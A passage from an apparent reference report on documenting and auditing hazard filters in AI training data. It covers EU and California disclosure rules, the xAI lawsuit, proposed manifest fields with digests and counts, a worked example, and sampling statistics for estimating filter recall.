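The Model Documentation Form is in the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that do not sign still have to prepare the same kind of information, although the Act exempts some open-source models. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter but not its transparency chapter.

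Providers use the form to describe how they obtained, selected and curated their data, including cleaning and filtering, and any measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. They keep the form and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to the information about curation, but not to the answer about detecting unsuitable sources.

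Of the four documents, this form is the most promising place to describe a hazard filter. "Unsuitable" covers more than "illegal", and a confidential answer can include details that would be dangerous to publish. But providers decide what is unsuitable, and the form's examples concern illegal content and personal data, so a provider could describe its filter for abuse images without mentioning biology.

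One general sentence might be enough for the form at first, but the AI Office can ask for more. Under the Act, it can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. An outside auditor has no right to see the form, but a provider could share it, and the auditor could then compare it with the provider's public statements.

Providers of the most advanced models have further duties to assess and reduce serious risks. The code's safety chapter lists filtering training data as one possible measure. A provider that relied on a hazard filter to reduce these risks would probably have to describe it to the AI Office, regardless of what it wrote about unsuitable data.

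### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher amount is the limit. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

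According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of the most advanced models received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because an engineer may know that a filter skipped half the files even if no published document shows it.

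The European Commission explains that the AI Office may verify whether a provider filled in the public summary template correctly, but will not check whether specific content was used in training. That limit was probably written with copyright in mind, but searching a corpus for pathogen research would be the same kind of check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

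### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems available to the public in California, including those released since January 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics. One topic is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose (text of the law on FindLaw).

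Under California's AB 2013, a developer could probably describe its filtering in one sentence, such as "Yes, we removed low-quality and harmful text to make the system more useful and safer." This is uncertain because the law requires a "high-level" summary without defining the term, as *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) points out.

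California legislators had considered asking for more. An earlier version of the bill required "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification", according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires developers to disclose only whether they did any of this and for what purpose. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that the requirement for a "high-level summary" also replaced a more burdensome one to describe each dataset.

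The question about purpose may be the most useful part for an auditor. A developer that filtered for hazards has a strong reason to mention safety, so an answer that mentions only quality would justify further questions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted their documentation by 1 January, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all 12 topics and Anthropic's as more structured. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that both are broad and omit details about particular datasets. OpenAI also groups data from across its systems, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An auditor could not use a general statement about filtering in such a summary to determine which models had filtered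 data.

Goodwin expects other developers, many of whom had been waiting for an example, to model their own summaries on these first ones.

AB 2013 contains no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money for monitoring and enforcement. Officials can easily see whether a company has posted a summary, but they would need the company's records to check whether its account of filtering is true. AB 2013 gives nobody a right to inspect those records.

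### The dispute over mandatory detail

xAI sued California shortly before the law took effect. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that disclosing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal.

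A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, but a broad ruling for xAI could make it harder for any state to require a more detailed public account of filtering.

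Business groups have also pressed for restraint. Richards (2025), writing to NIST for the US Chamber of Commerce about the earlier outline, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities" that support innovation and competitiveness. Documentation takes staff time, and a small developer may have nobody to spare. But Amironesei and Dunietz report that many companies told NIST that a common format would reduce the work. The summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found also suggest that limited resources are not the main obstacle, since several small developers had published one before the richest companies did.

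The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports California's law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted NIST to go further than its outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the group asked for disclosure of any overlap between training and test data, and for fuller treatment of how organisations make decisions. NIST's 2026 draft recommends a governance field but still leaves out documentation of whole AI systems.

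Most of this dispute is about what companies must tell the public. xAI's argument about rivals is much weaker when only a regulator or an auditor bound by confidentiality sees what a company discloses. The case for public disclosure is also weaker for hazard filters than for copyright. An illustrator has to know that a company used a drawing before she can object, but few members of the public could use a classifier threshold. Lawmakers who wanted better evidence about hazard filters could therefore require detailed confidential records and leave the public summaries short.

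## Which fields would an audit-grade manifest need?

Before a regulator or an auditor could demand a detailed confidential record of a hazard filter, somebody would have to decide what the record should contain. The most useful form would be a manifest, which lists the exact files in a corpus and the processing steps that produced them. A manifest is audit-grade if it is specific enough for an auditor to test the developer's claims against files, software and logs.

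The list of fields below is this reference's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it in an audit. A statement that data was filtered combines five claims: the filter existed as described, it covered all the data it should have, it removed what the developer intended at a stated error rate, the developer trained the model on the filtered data, and someone made the record at the time and nobody has altered it since. The list includes a field only if, without it, one of these claims could be false and an auditor wouldn't notice.

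### How digests identify files

Much of a manifest depends on digests. The usual method, SHA-256, is a fixed calculation that uses every byte of a file of any size to produce 256 bits. Changing a single letter changes about half of those bits, so two nearly identical files have very different digests. Cryptographers know of no practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If an auditor computes a file's digest and it matches the one in the manifest, the auditor can safely assume that it is the same file.

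Comparing digests works only for exact copies. If an engineer compresses the documents differently, changes their order or splits them across more files, the digests change even though the text doesn't. Developers often do all of this before training, and they also convert the text into tokens. A manifest therefore needs an entry for each change, with digests from before and after. Otherwise an auditor can't connect the filtered files to the ones used in training.

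For a corpus of thousands of files, the developer can list the digests of all the files and then compute a digest of the list. Altering any file changes its digest and therefore the list's digest. A training program can then identify the whole corpus in one line of its log. Croissant has a place for such a list, because MLCommons allows a Croissant file to take its set of files from a separate manifest, which can have its own digest.

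Publishing the wrong digests can reveal dangerous information. If a developer published a digest for each removed document, anyone with a copy of Common Crawl could extract the text in the same way, compute a digest for every page and use the matches to list the hazardous pages. Publishing a separate digest for each blocklist term would be just as risky, because people could compute digests for the names of all known pathogens and check for matches. One digest for the whole blocklist is much safer to share.

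### Input files and scope

The manifest should first list the files as they were before filtering, with each file's digest, document count and source, such as a particular snapshot of Common Crawl. These fields support the claim about coverage. Without the list, an auditor can check only the files that the developer chooses to show. The digests let the auditor detect whether the developer has supplied a different copy of the raw data, perhaps by mistake. The auditor also needs the counts to tell whether 12,000 removed documents were 1% of the data or a third of it.

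Filtering software can list only the files it received. The manifest therefore also needs a scope section that lists every source used in every training stage and marks it as filtered or exempt, with a reason for each exemption. This section also supports the claim about coverage. The developer should compile it from purchase records, crawl logs and training settings, not from the filter's log.

Some exemptions are reasonable. A developer might exempt computer code from a biology filter because code contains very little about growing viruses. But if the manifest doesn't list an exemption, an auditor may never find out about it and have the chance to examine or dispute it.

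The manifest has to cover each training stage separately because filters can differ between stages, as some did in Deep Ignorance. If the scope section left out the stages, a developer could truthfully write "we filtered our pretraining data" even if it had used unfiltered specialist papers in the final stage.

### The exact version of the filter

To repeat the filtering, an auditor needs the code version, the blocklist, the classifier, the threshold and the unit of removal. These fields all support the claim that the filter existed as described.

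The code version should identify one exact state of the program, including its settings. If the manifest gave only the program's name, an auditor would have to run the current version and could not tell whether a different result came from a false record or a later update. The code also specifies details that a written description leaves out, such as how many listed terms a document must contain before it goes to the classifier.

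The blocklist and the classifier each need a digest. Developers may add terms to a blocklist without changing its name, and a retrained classifier gives different scores to the same documents. A digest also lets a developer show the blocklist to an auditor in confidence and prove that it is the one recorded in the manifest.

The threshold needs its own field because it can greatly change how many documents a filter removes. In the final stage of Deep Ignorance, the same blocklist and classifier removed more than twice as many documents at one threshold as at another.

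The manifest would need a field for the unit of removal, which can be a document, a passage or a token. Without this field, a token-level filter might appear to have done nothing.

Even with all of these fields, a rerun may not match the original exactly. Different processors can round a classifier's calculations differently, so a few documents with scores very close to the threshold may be kept in one run and removed in the other. The developer should record how many mismatches to expect. Otherwise the auditor would have to guess whether 20 mismatches were due to rounding or to a more serious problem.

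### Results for each file

For every input file, the filtering software should record how many documents went in, how many the blocklist flagged, how many the filter removed and how many it kept. An auditor can use these counts to check whether the filter processed the whole corpus. If the software crashed partway through a file or skipped a format it couldn't read, the overall removal rate of a large corpus would hardly change. With separate counts for each file, the auditor could notice a collection of virology papers with no removals, or a file whose output has 50,000 fewer documents than its input although the filter removed only 1,000.

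The manifest should also show where the developer keeps the removed documents, who has access to them and when the developer plans to delete them. To check the claim about the error rate, an auditor needs a sample of these documents to estimate precision. If the auditor knows the deletion date, they can ask the developer to postpone it before the documents are gone.

### Measured error

Recall and precision are hard to interpret by themselves. To support the claim about the error rate, the manifest also needs the test set's digest, its size, the share of hazardous documents in it, the source of the documents, and who labelled them and by what definition of "hazardous". The source matters because, as the experiment at Anthropic suggests, a filter can do well on synthetic documents and badly on real ones. The manifest should also state whether each figure is for the whole filter or for one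 stage, and whether the developer used the same documents to choose the threshold, since doing so tends to inflate the results.

The manifest needs a separate field for uncertainty because developers may have few hazardous documents for testing. If a filter catches 18 of 20 hazardous test documents, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it catches 180 of 200, the range is about 85% to 93%. These 95% confidence intervals account only for chance in which documents were in the test. Wrong labels or an unrepresentative test set could make the error larger.

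Recall can also vary widely between topics. A filter that caught 89 out of 90 documents on explosives and 1 out of 10 on virology would have an overall recall of 90%. The manifest should therefore give separate results for each topic and language. The developer should probably keep these results confidential.

### Output files and the training run

The manifest needs a digest and a document count for every output file and every later version of it. It also needs an identifier for each training run that used the files, along with the run's own list of what it read. That list should include digests, document counts and the number of passes over each file. These fields support the claim that the developer trained the model on the filtered data. Without them, even a perfect filtering log would not rule out that the model was trained on an old, unfiltered copy.

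The training software has to produce this list itself. If an engineer copied the digests from the filtering log into the training record, the two would match whatever the run had read. The number of passes is necessary because a run that reads some files more than once, as in Deep Ignorance, can legitimately read more documents than the filter kept.

The manifest should also contain a digest of the finished model, so that an auditor can tell whether the model they are examining came from that run. In NIST's default profile for models, Amironesei and Dunietz include an optional cryptographic signature for the model's files, which would serve the same purpose.

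### Dates, signatures and changes

The software should record when each step started and ended, because without dates an auditor can't distinguish a log made at the time from a later reconstruction. A named person should sign the finished manifest, since otherwise it may be unclear who is responsible for a false entry. Anyone who corrects the manifest later should add a new entry with a date and a reason, and leave the old entry in place. Without this change history, a developer could replace an embarrassing number and leave no trace.

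To sign a manifest digitally, a person uses a secret key to compute a string from its text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. But the signature does not prove when the manifest was signed, because the signer can enter any date.

A developer can show that a manifest wasn't backdated by sending its digest to an auditor or regulator on the day the filtering finishes. The digest reveals practically nothing about the blocklist or the data. If the developer produces a manifest with the same digest two years later, the auditor knows that it already existed on that day.

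### A worked example

Suppose a developer starts with a corpus of 1,000,000 documents in ten files of 100,000 each. The manifest contains these totals:

| Step | Documents |
|---|---|
| Went into the filter | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 80,000 |
| Removed by the classifier | 12,000 |
| Kept | 988,000 |
| Read by the training run | 990,500 |

The filter's counts are consistent with each other, but the training run read 2,500 more documents than they account for. The blocklist left 920,000 documents unflagged, and the classifier approved 68,000 of the 80,000 it flagged, so 988,000 documents passed the filter. The training run read 990,500.

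The developer might have written in a datasheet: "We used a blocklist and a classifier to remove documents about weapons and pathogens. The final dataset has 988,000 documents." Both sentences would be true, but a reader couldn't compare the 988,000 with the number of documents used in a training run, because none of the datasheet questions covers that number.

The gap is about 0.25% of the data the run read and could be harmless. To find the cause, an auditor would compare the digests in the training run's list with those of the input and output files.

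| Possible cause | What the auditor would find |
|---|---|
| The run read a small filtered file of 2,500 documents twice | The same output digest appears twice in the run's list |
| The training software split 2,500 long documents in two and counted the pieces | Every digest matches an output file |
| Somebody added 2,500 documents after the filter ran | One digest matches neither an input file nor an output file |
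| The run read the unfiltered version of one file | One digest matches an input file |

The first cause is possible only if the developer divided the output into smaller files than the original ten. The second is a reason to define "document" the same way throughout the manifest, so that auditors don't waste time on gaps like this one.

The last cause would be the most serious. Suppose file 7 contains scientific papers, and the filter removed 2,500 of its 100,000 documents. If the run read the original file 7 by mistake, it would have read exactly 2,500 extra documents, all of which the filter had rejected. These make up 21% of everything the filter removed. If the filter had a recall of 90%, and its removals from file 7 were as accurate as its others, only about 71% of the hazardous documents would have stayed out of training.

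An auditor should compare the digests even when the counts agree, because a run could leave out 2,500 filtered documents, read 2,500 unfiltered ones instead, and still total 988,000 documents.

### What existing formats ask for

The next table compares the list with the four formats described earlier. "Defined" means the format has an optional field with a set meaning for the fact. "Free text" means a developer could mention the fact in a broader written answer, such as the one on preprocessing. "Lacks" means the format has no suitable place for it. The last column refers to NIST's default dataset profile.

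| Field | Datasheets | Data cards | Croissant 1.1 | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input files with digests | Lacks | Lacks | Defined | Lacks |
| Input document count | Free text | Free text | Defined | Free text |
| Sources and training stages covered, exemptions | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Versions of the code, blocklist and classifier | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
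| Threshold and unit of removal | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Documents removed | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Location of removed documents | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Error rates, test set and uncertainty | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Output files with digests | Lacks | Lacks | File list required, digests defined | Defined |
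| Output document count | Free text | Free text | Defined | Defined |
| Training run and the files it read | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |
| Date of filtering | Free text | Free text | Defined | Free text |
| Signature | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks | Defined |
| Change history | Free text | Free text | Free text | Record's version number required, change log defined |

None of the four formats requires information about the filter or has a place to list the files that a training run read. In the worked example, a developer could have completed any of them without including the number 990,500.

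Croissant and the NIST draft are better at identifying the finished dataset. Croissant also covers the input files, because a developer can link to the source corpus, which can have its own Croissant file with digests and counts. Amironesei and Dunietz require enough information to determine whether a given dataset is the one described. Digests would be a much safer way to meet this requirement than a name and a version number, because a filtered corpus and its unfiltered original could easily have the same name.

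The NIST draft's dataset size field would not always help reconcile counts, because developers may give the size in tokens or bytes instead of documents. They can also describe the data's chain of custody in an optional field, but that description would be free text too.

Making free-text questions machine-readable does not add the missing facts. Monarch Initiative's *Subset* documents a version of the datasheet questions that software can process, with separate categories for cleaning, preprocessing and saved raw data. A program could use it to find every answer about cleaning, but would still have to interpret a sentence such as "we removed harmful content".

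### Fields that other formats supply

Some of the missing fields exist in formats for bills of materials. The SPDX 3.0.1 specification (2024) includes a profile for datasets. It requires a build time and a release time, which help date the record, and the name of the dataset's originator. The preprocessing field is optional free text, with "removal of tokens" among the examples. The integrity check, which can hold a digest, and the dataset's version number are also optional.

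SPDX gives the dataset's size in bytes, which an auditor could not reconcile with a document count because documents vary so much in length.

Developers could record a threshold more precisely by describing the hazard classifier as a separate item. SPDX's separate profile for AI models requires a version number and has optional name-and-value entries for metrics and decision thresholds. A developer could enter "recall: 0.9" and "threshold: 0.8" as machine-readable values. This is closer to what an auditor needs than anything in the four formats above, although each developer would still choose and define the names.

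SPDX also has a confidentiality field for datasets, with four levels named after colours. The strictest, red, is for data that the holder may share only with named recipients, which would suit a file of removed documents. SPDX may become more widely known, because ISO has a draft international standard based on SPDX 3 that covers the dataset and AI profiles.

Erfan and colleagues used another bill-of-materials format, CycloneDX, for their 97,940 models. Every bill had a serial number and a version number, which would help an auditor tell one edition of a record from another. The tool that generated the bills always filled in these fields, so their complete coverage is not evidence that publishers kept careful records.

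Erfan and colleagues also describe research tools that could help link data to training. AIBoMGen generates a signed bill of materials during training, with details of the datasets and their digests. AICert combines the training settings, dataset digests and model outputs in a proof that depends on the computer's hardware. Such tools could show which files a training run read, but not whether anyone had filtered them, so the auditor would still have to compare the digests with the filter's output.

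The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large American companies and institutions, proposed a broader set of eight provenance standards. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they cover a dataset's source, lineage, data type, generation date and method, privacy safeguards, permitted uses, and the rights attached to it. A developer could name the unfiltered corpus under the lineage standard and might mention the filter under the generation method standard, but none of the eight is specifically about filtering.

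The Alliance's labels also apply to whole datasets. In the worked example, the corpus would have one label for all ten files, so the label could not show that the training run had used the wrong version of file 7.

The standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop the Alliance's work into formal technical standards, with support from companies including IBM and Microsoft. The committee published a draft in May 2026. According to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), one purpose of the draft standard is to let software validate a dataset's origin, quality, intended use and lifecycle. If companies adopt the standard for other reasons, auditors could get the general provenance fields from it and request the filtering fields separately.

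### Adding the rest to Croissant

A safety institute, a group of auditors or MLCommons could publish a vocabulary for hazard filtering. It would be a public web page that gives each term a name, definition, unit and expected type of value. Developers could use the terms in a Croissant file by adding the page's address at the top.

MLCommons allows outside terms on individual files as well as on whole datasets, so the counts could go next to each file's digest. The entry for file 7 might look like this, with invented terms beginning with `haz:` and a placeholder for the digest:

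```json
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "part-07-filtered",
  "contentUrl": "part-07-filtered.parquet",
  "encodingFormat": "application/vnd.apache.parquet",
  "sha256": "(64-character digest)",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "part-07-raw" },
  "haz:documentsIn": 100000,
  "haz:documentsRemoved": 2500,
  "haz:documentsKept": 97500
}
```

Most of the work would be in writing the definitions. For example, `haz:documentsRemoved` should exclude duplicates and spam that other filters removed. Otherwise a developer could report a large number without removing anything hazardous. The classifier's recall and the whole filter's recall should have separate terms, and the unit of removal should have a short list of permitted values.

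Somebody would also need to write a program to check the entries, since general Croissant software may ignore terms defined outside Croissant. The program could test whether each digest has 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the numbers of removed and kept documents add up to the number that went in, and whether every file in the training run's list is also in the filter's output. In the worked example, the last test would have found the mistake in file 7 automatically.

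A Croissant file describes a dataset, so the training run would need its own record. Croissant's provenance vocabulary could cover this, because W3C's *PROV-DM* includes activities that use existing files as well as those that create new ones. *PROV-DM* also has extension points for specialised information, so developers could use the same hazard-filtering terms in both records. Its "bundle" feature, which describes the provenance of a provenance record, would suit recording who wrote the manifest and when.

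Software can fill in many of these fields. *dataprov*, a small Python library from RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, records the steps of a processing pipeline in W3C's format and computes SHA-256 digests for the data files. A developer would still have to supply the reasons for exemptions, the definition of "hazardous" and the test results.

### Adding the rest to NIST's template

A NIST profile would be better for making the fields compulsory, at least for developers who claim to follow it. Amironesei and Dunietz let a profile require a field in some circumstances and not others. A hazard-filtering profile could apply its requirements only to developers who publicly claim to have filtered out dangerous material, without adding work for the rest.

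The new fields would fit best under data preprocessing. The default profile only recommends the preprocessing field, but under NIST's rules a required subfield needs a required parent, so the profile's writers would have to require preprocessing under the same condition as the new fields. They should be careful about which fields they only recommend, because a document can omit those and still conform. However, NIST's draft allows a certification scheme to require fields that a profile only recommends.

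A profile can also list information that developers must leave out, which could keep blocklist terms and the filter's results on its weakest topics out of public documents. In some fields, developers may give a reference instead of the information itself, so they could publish the overall counts and the manifest's digest and give the full manifest only to auditors.

Developers can start keeping records without waiting for either format, and some fields are much harder to fill in later than others. A developer can measure the filter's precision a year after filtering if the removed documents still exist, but it may be impossible to find out which files a training run read if nobody logged them.

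## How far could an auditor rely on a completed manifest?

An auditor who has the files and the developer's completed manifest can check some entries by computer. Others require specialists to read documents, and the auditor can only take the developer's word for a few.

| How the auditor can test it | Entries |
|---|---|
| With the manifest and the files | Digests, document counts, versions of the code, blocklist and classifier, threshold, unit of removal, signature |
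| Only by having people read a sample | Recall, precision, results for each topic and language |
| Mostly by taking the developer's word | That the list of sources is complete, that the developer used no other data, that the input files are the data as first collected |

An entry's place in the table can depend on what the developer did earlier. An auditor must take the developer's word for the filtering date unless the auditor received the manifest's digest that day. The auditor must also take the developer's word for the stated precision if the developer has deleted the documents it filtered out.

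### What a matching digest shows

A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the digest, but not that the manifest describes the file correctly. If the manifest describes a file as "biology papers, filtered at a threshold of 0.8", the digest will match even if the real threshold was 0.5 or the papers are about medieval history.

The auditor can test the description of the filtering by rerunning the recorded filter on the recorded input. If the result matches the recorded output, apart from a few documents that rounding can explain, the description is correct for that file.

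Rerunning a filter takes little computing power compared with training a model. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training, and their whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. For a much larger corpus, an auditor could rerun the filter on a random sample of files.

No test of the files can show that the developer used no other data. The training run's list contains the files that the software recorded, but the auditor also needs to know that the list is complete and that no further training followed. The finished model's digest helps rule out further training, which would change the digest. The auditor can also interview engineers and look at records kept for other reasons, such as invoices and storage logs. This evidence can contradict the developer's claim or make it more believable, but it can't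 prove it.

### How many hazardous documents could a clean sample miss?

The auditor has to test recall separately because the filter's log does not show which of the kept documents are hazardous. In the invented corpus, the filter removed 12,000 of 1,000,000 documents. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of the remaining 988,000 at random, specialists read them all, and none is hazardous.

If a share p of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance that all 3,000 are harmless is (1 − p)^3000. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

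p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, a shortcut used by drug safety specialists. If there are no cases among n patients, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows for up to 988 hazardous documents among the 988,000.

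To turn this into a recall figure, the auditor also needs a sample of the removed documents. Suppose specialists read 400 of the 12,000 removed documents and find 300 hazardous, which suggests that about 9,000 of the 12,000 were hazardous. The original corpus then contained at most about 9,988 hazardous documents, so recall is at least 9,000/9,988, or about 90%. The 9,000 is also an estimate, but its uncertainty makes little difference. The true number of hazardous documents removed could plausibly be as low as 8,500, and the minimum recall would still be close to 90%.

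The same clean sample can be much less informative about other corpora:

| Corpus | Hazardous documents removed | Possible number missed | Minimum recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented corpus, 988,000 kept | 9,000 | 988 | 90% |
| Rarer hazards, 997,000 kept | 900 | 997 | 47% |
| Invented corpus scaled up, 1 billion kept | 9.1 million | 1 million | 90% |

The second row uses the corpus from the beginning of this reference, in which the filter caught 900 hazardous documents and missed 100, for a true recall of 90%. If an auditor found no hazardous documents in a sample of 3,000, they could conclude only that recall is at least 47%. About 74% of samples that size would include none of the 100 missed documents.

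Medical researchers have also run into this problem. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for molecular markers that occur in liver cancer but not in normal tissue. When the researchers applied the rule of three, the number of markers with good evidence of absence from normal tissue fell from 981 to 8 under one of their criteria.

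In the scaled-up corpus, the minimum recall is still 90%, but the filter could have missed a million documents, or a billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues raised their filtered models' hazard scores by training them on about 300 million tokens of hazardous papers. Hazardous text scattered through a huge corpus would probably have less effect than the same amount concentrated in a final round of training. An auditor should still report the possible number of missed documents next to the recall. To show that a filter had missed no more than 1,000 documents out of a billion, specialists would have to read three million documents and find none hazardous.

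The auditor should also draw a sample from the files the training run read, which may differ from the filter's output. In the earlier example, the run mistakenly read the unfiltered version of file 7, which included 2,500 documents the filter had rejected. If three quarters of those were hazardous, a random sample of 3,000 documents from the run's files would contain about six of the hazardous ones, while a sample from the filter's output would contain none of them.

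### Lessons from document review in lawsuits

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of company documents for the ones relevant to a case. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise the common practice of sampling 385 or 2,400 documents and quoting a margin of error of 5% or 2%, respectively. Those margins apply to proportions of the whole sample, but recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in it, so its margin can be several times larger. In the invented corpus, a random sample of 2,400 documents from before filtering would include about 24 hazardous ones, and the recall estimate would be based only on those.

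Repeating a test until it succeeds also weakens the result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes review teams that check a sample of unread documents, resume work if they find anything relevant, and later draw another sample. If 988 hazardous documents remained in the invented corpus, one sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. If ten separate samples were drawn without improving the filter, the chance that at least one contained none would be about 40%. The manifest should therefore record every test, including failed ones, and the auditor should decide the size of the final sample in advance.

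### Why sample near the classifier threshold?

Most documents in a random sample will be obviously harmless, such as recipes and football reports. Reviewers can find missed hazardous documents faster by checking those that scored just below the classifier's threshold for removal.

Suppose the filter missed 500 hazardous documents, 400 of which are among the 10,000 with scores just below the threshold. A random sample of 3,000 kept documents would contain one or two of the 500 on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none. If the auditor took 1,000 documents from just below the threshold and 2,000 from the rest, the reviewers would find about 40 hazardous documents, and the auditor could estimate that the group near the threshold contains roughly 400.

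This method is called stratified sampling, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the auditor weights each group's result by the group's size. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend it in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* to social media platforms, which must report on their automated moderation under EU law. In the paper's simulations, it reduced the number of posts that people had to label.

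*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested how well a language model identified paragraphs about wages, which made up only about 7% of the text at the chosen threshold. The researchers sorted the paragraphs into ten groups by score and sampled 60 from each. The average recall estimate was about 95%, the same as with random sampling, but the spread of the estimates was 0.014 instead of 0.034.

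But a classifier may give very low scores to the hazards it is worst at recognising. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) warns that sampling by score alone can miss a whole group of such records, and recommends giving every record some minimum chance of selection. The invented filter's classifier also never scored the 920,000 documents that the blocklist left unflagged. An auditor could run the classifier on those too, or preferably use a different one that might not miss the same hazards.

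Sampling mostly near the threshold also leaves more uncertainty about the rest of the corpus. If the 2,000 documents sampled from the rest were all harmless, there could still be up to 1,467 hazardous documents among the other 978,000. A sample near the threshold is therefore good for finding and counting borderline mistakes, but an auditor still needs a large random sample to put an upper bound on the number of other mistakes.

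### How reviewers' errors change the result

The calculations so far assume that the specialists judge every document correctly. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert sorted a whole collection and a second expert judged the result, recall and precision would typically both be about 65%. If the specialists recognised only 65% of hazardous documents, a clean sample of 3,000 would allow for 1,520 missed documents instead of 988, and the minimum recall would fall from 90% to 86%.

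False alarms can distort the result much more, because there are so many harmless documents to misjudge. Suppose the filter missed nothing, but reviewers wrongly marked one harmless document in 200 as hazardous. They would report 15 hazardous documents in the sample of 3,000. The auditor would estimate that the filter missed 4,940 documents and had a recall of only about 65%.

False alarms are easy to correct because a second specialist only has to reread the 15 flagged documents. Overlooked hazards are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 2,985. An auditor can estimate how many the reviewers overlook by mixing in some documents already known to be hazardous and counting how many of those the reviewers recognise.

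Reviewers should not know whether the filter kept or removed a document, because a reviewer who knows that it passed may be too quick to call it harmless. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer.

### Is a manifest too much work?

Software can fill in many of the fields in this kind of manifest as it runs, which reduces the effort that developers could reasonably object to. Setting this up takes some engineering, but each later corpus then requires very little work.

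Labelling test documents is probably the most expensive work left for people. A specialist who spent two minutes on each document would need 100 hours to label a sample of 3,000, not counting any second opinions. A small developer might struggle to afford that, but it could share test documents with other developers who use the same definition.

### Keeping dangerous details out of public view

The developer could give auditors the full manifest and publish a shorter version that keeps the blocklist and other dangerous details private. The public version would include total counts, training stages, overall recall and one digest of the full manifest. If the auditor quoted the same digest in a public report, readers would know that the auditor had examined the manifest the developer had committed to.

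Researchers already restrict access to material like this. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist using a collection of biology papers that is available only to people who register and apply.

AI companies have also begun to give outside evaluators more information than they publish. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

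Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and whether they depended on redacted material, but readers could not weigh much of that evidence themselves. A developer could give the same commercial reason for redacting large parts of a filter's manifest. Agreeing before the audit on which totals to publish would limit this.

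In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that opaque judgement is a poor basis for safety standards, and that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, for which there are no settled measurements. A filter's manifest would consist largely of structured claims, but outsiders would still have to rely on the auditor to tell them whether the filter caught the most dangerous documents, which is the most sensitive part.

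Giving auditors confidential material creates another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March of that year attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Removed documents would be safest if they stayed on the developer's own computers and auditors read them there.

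### What if experts disagree about what is hazardous?

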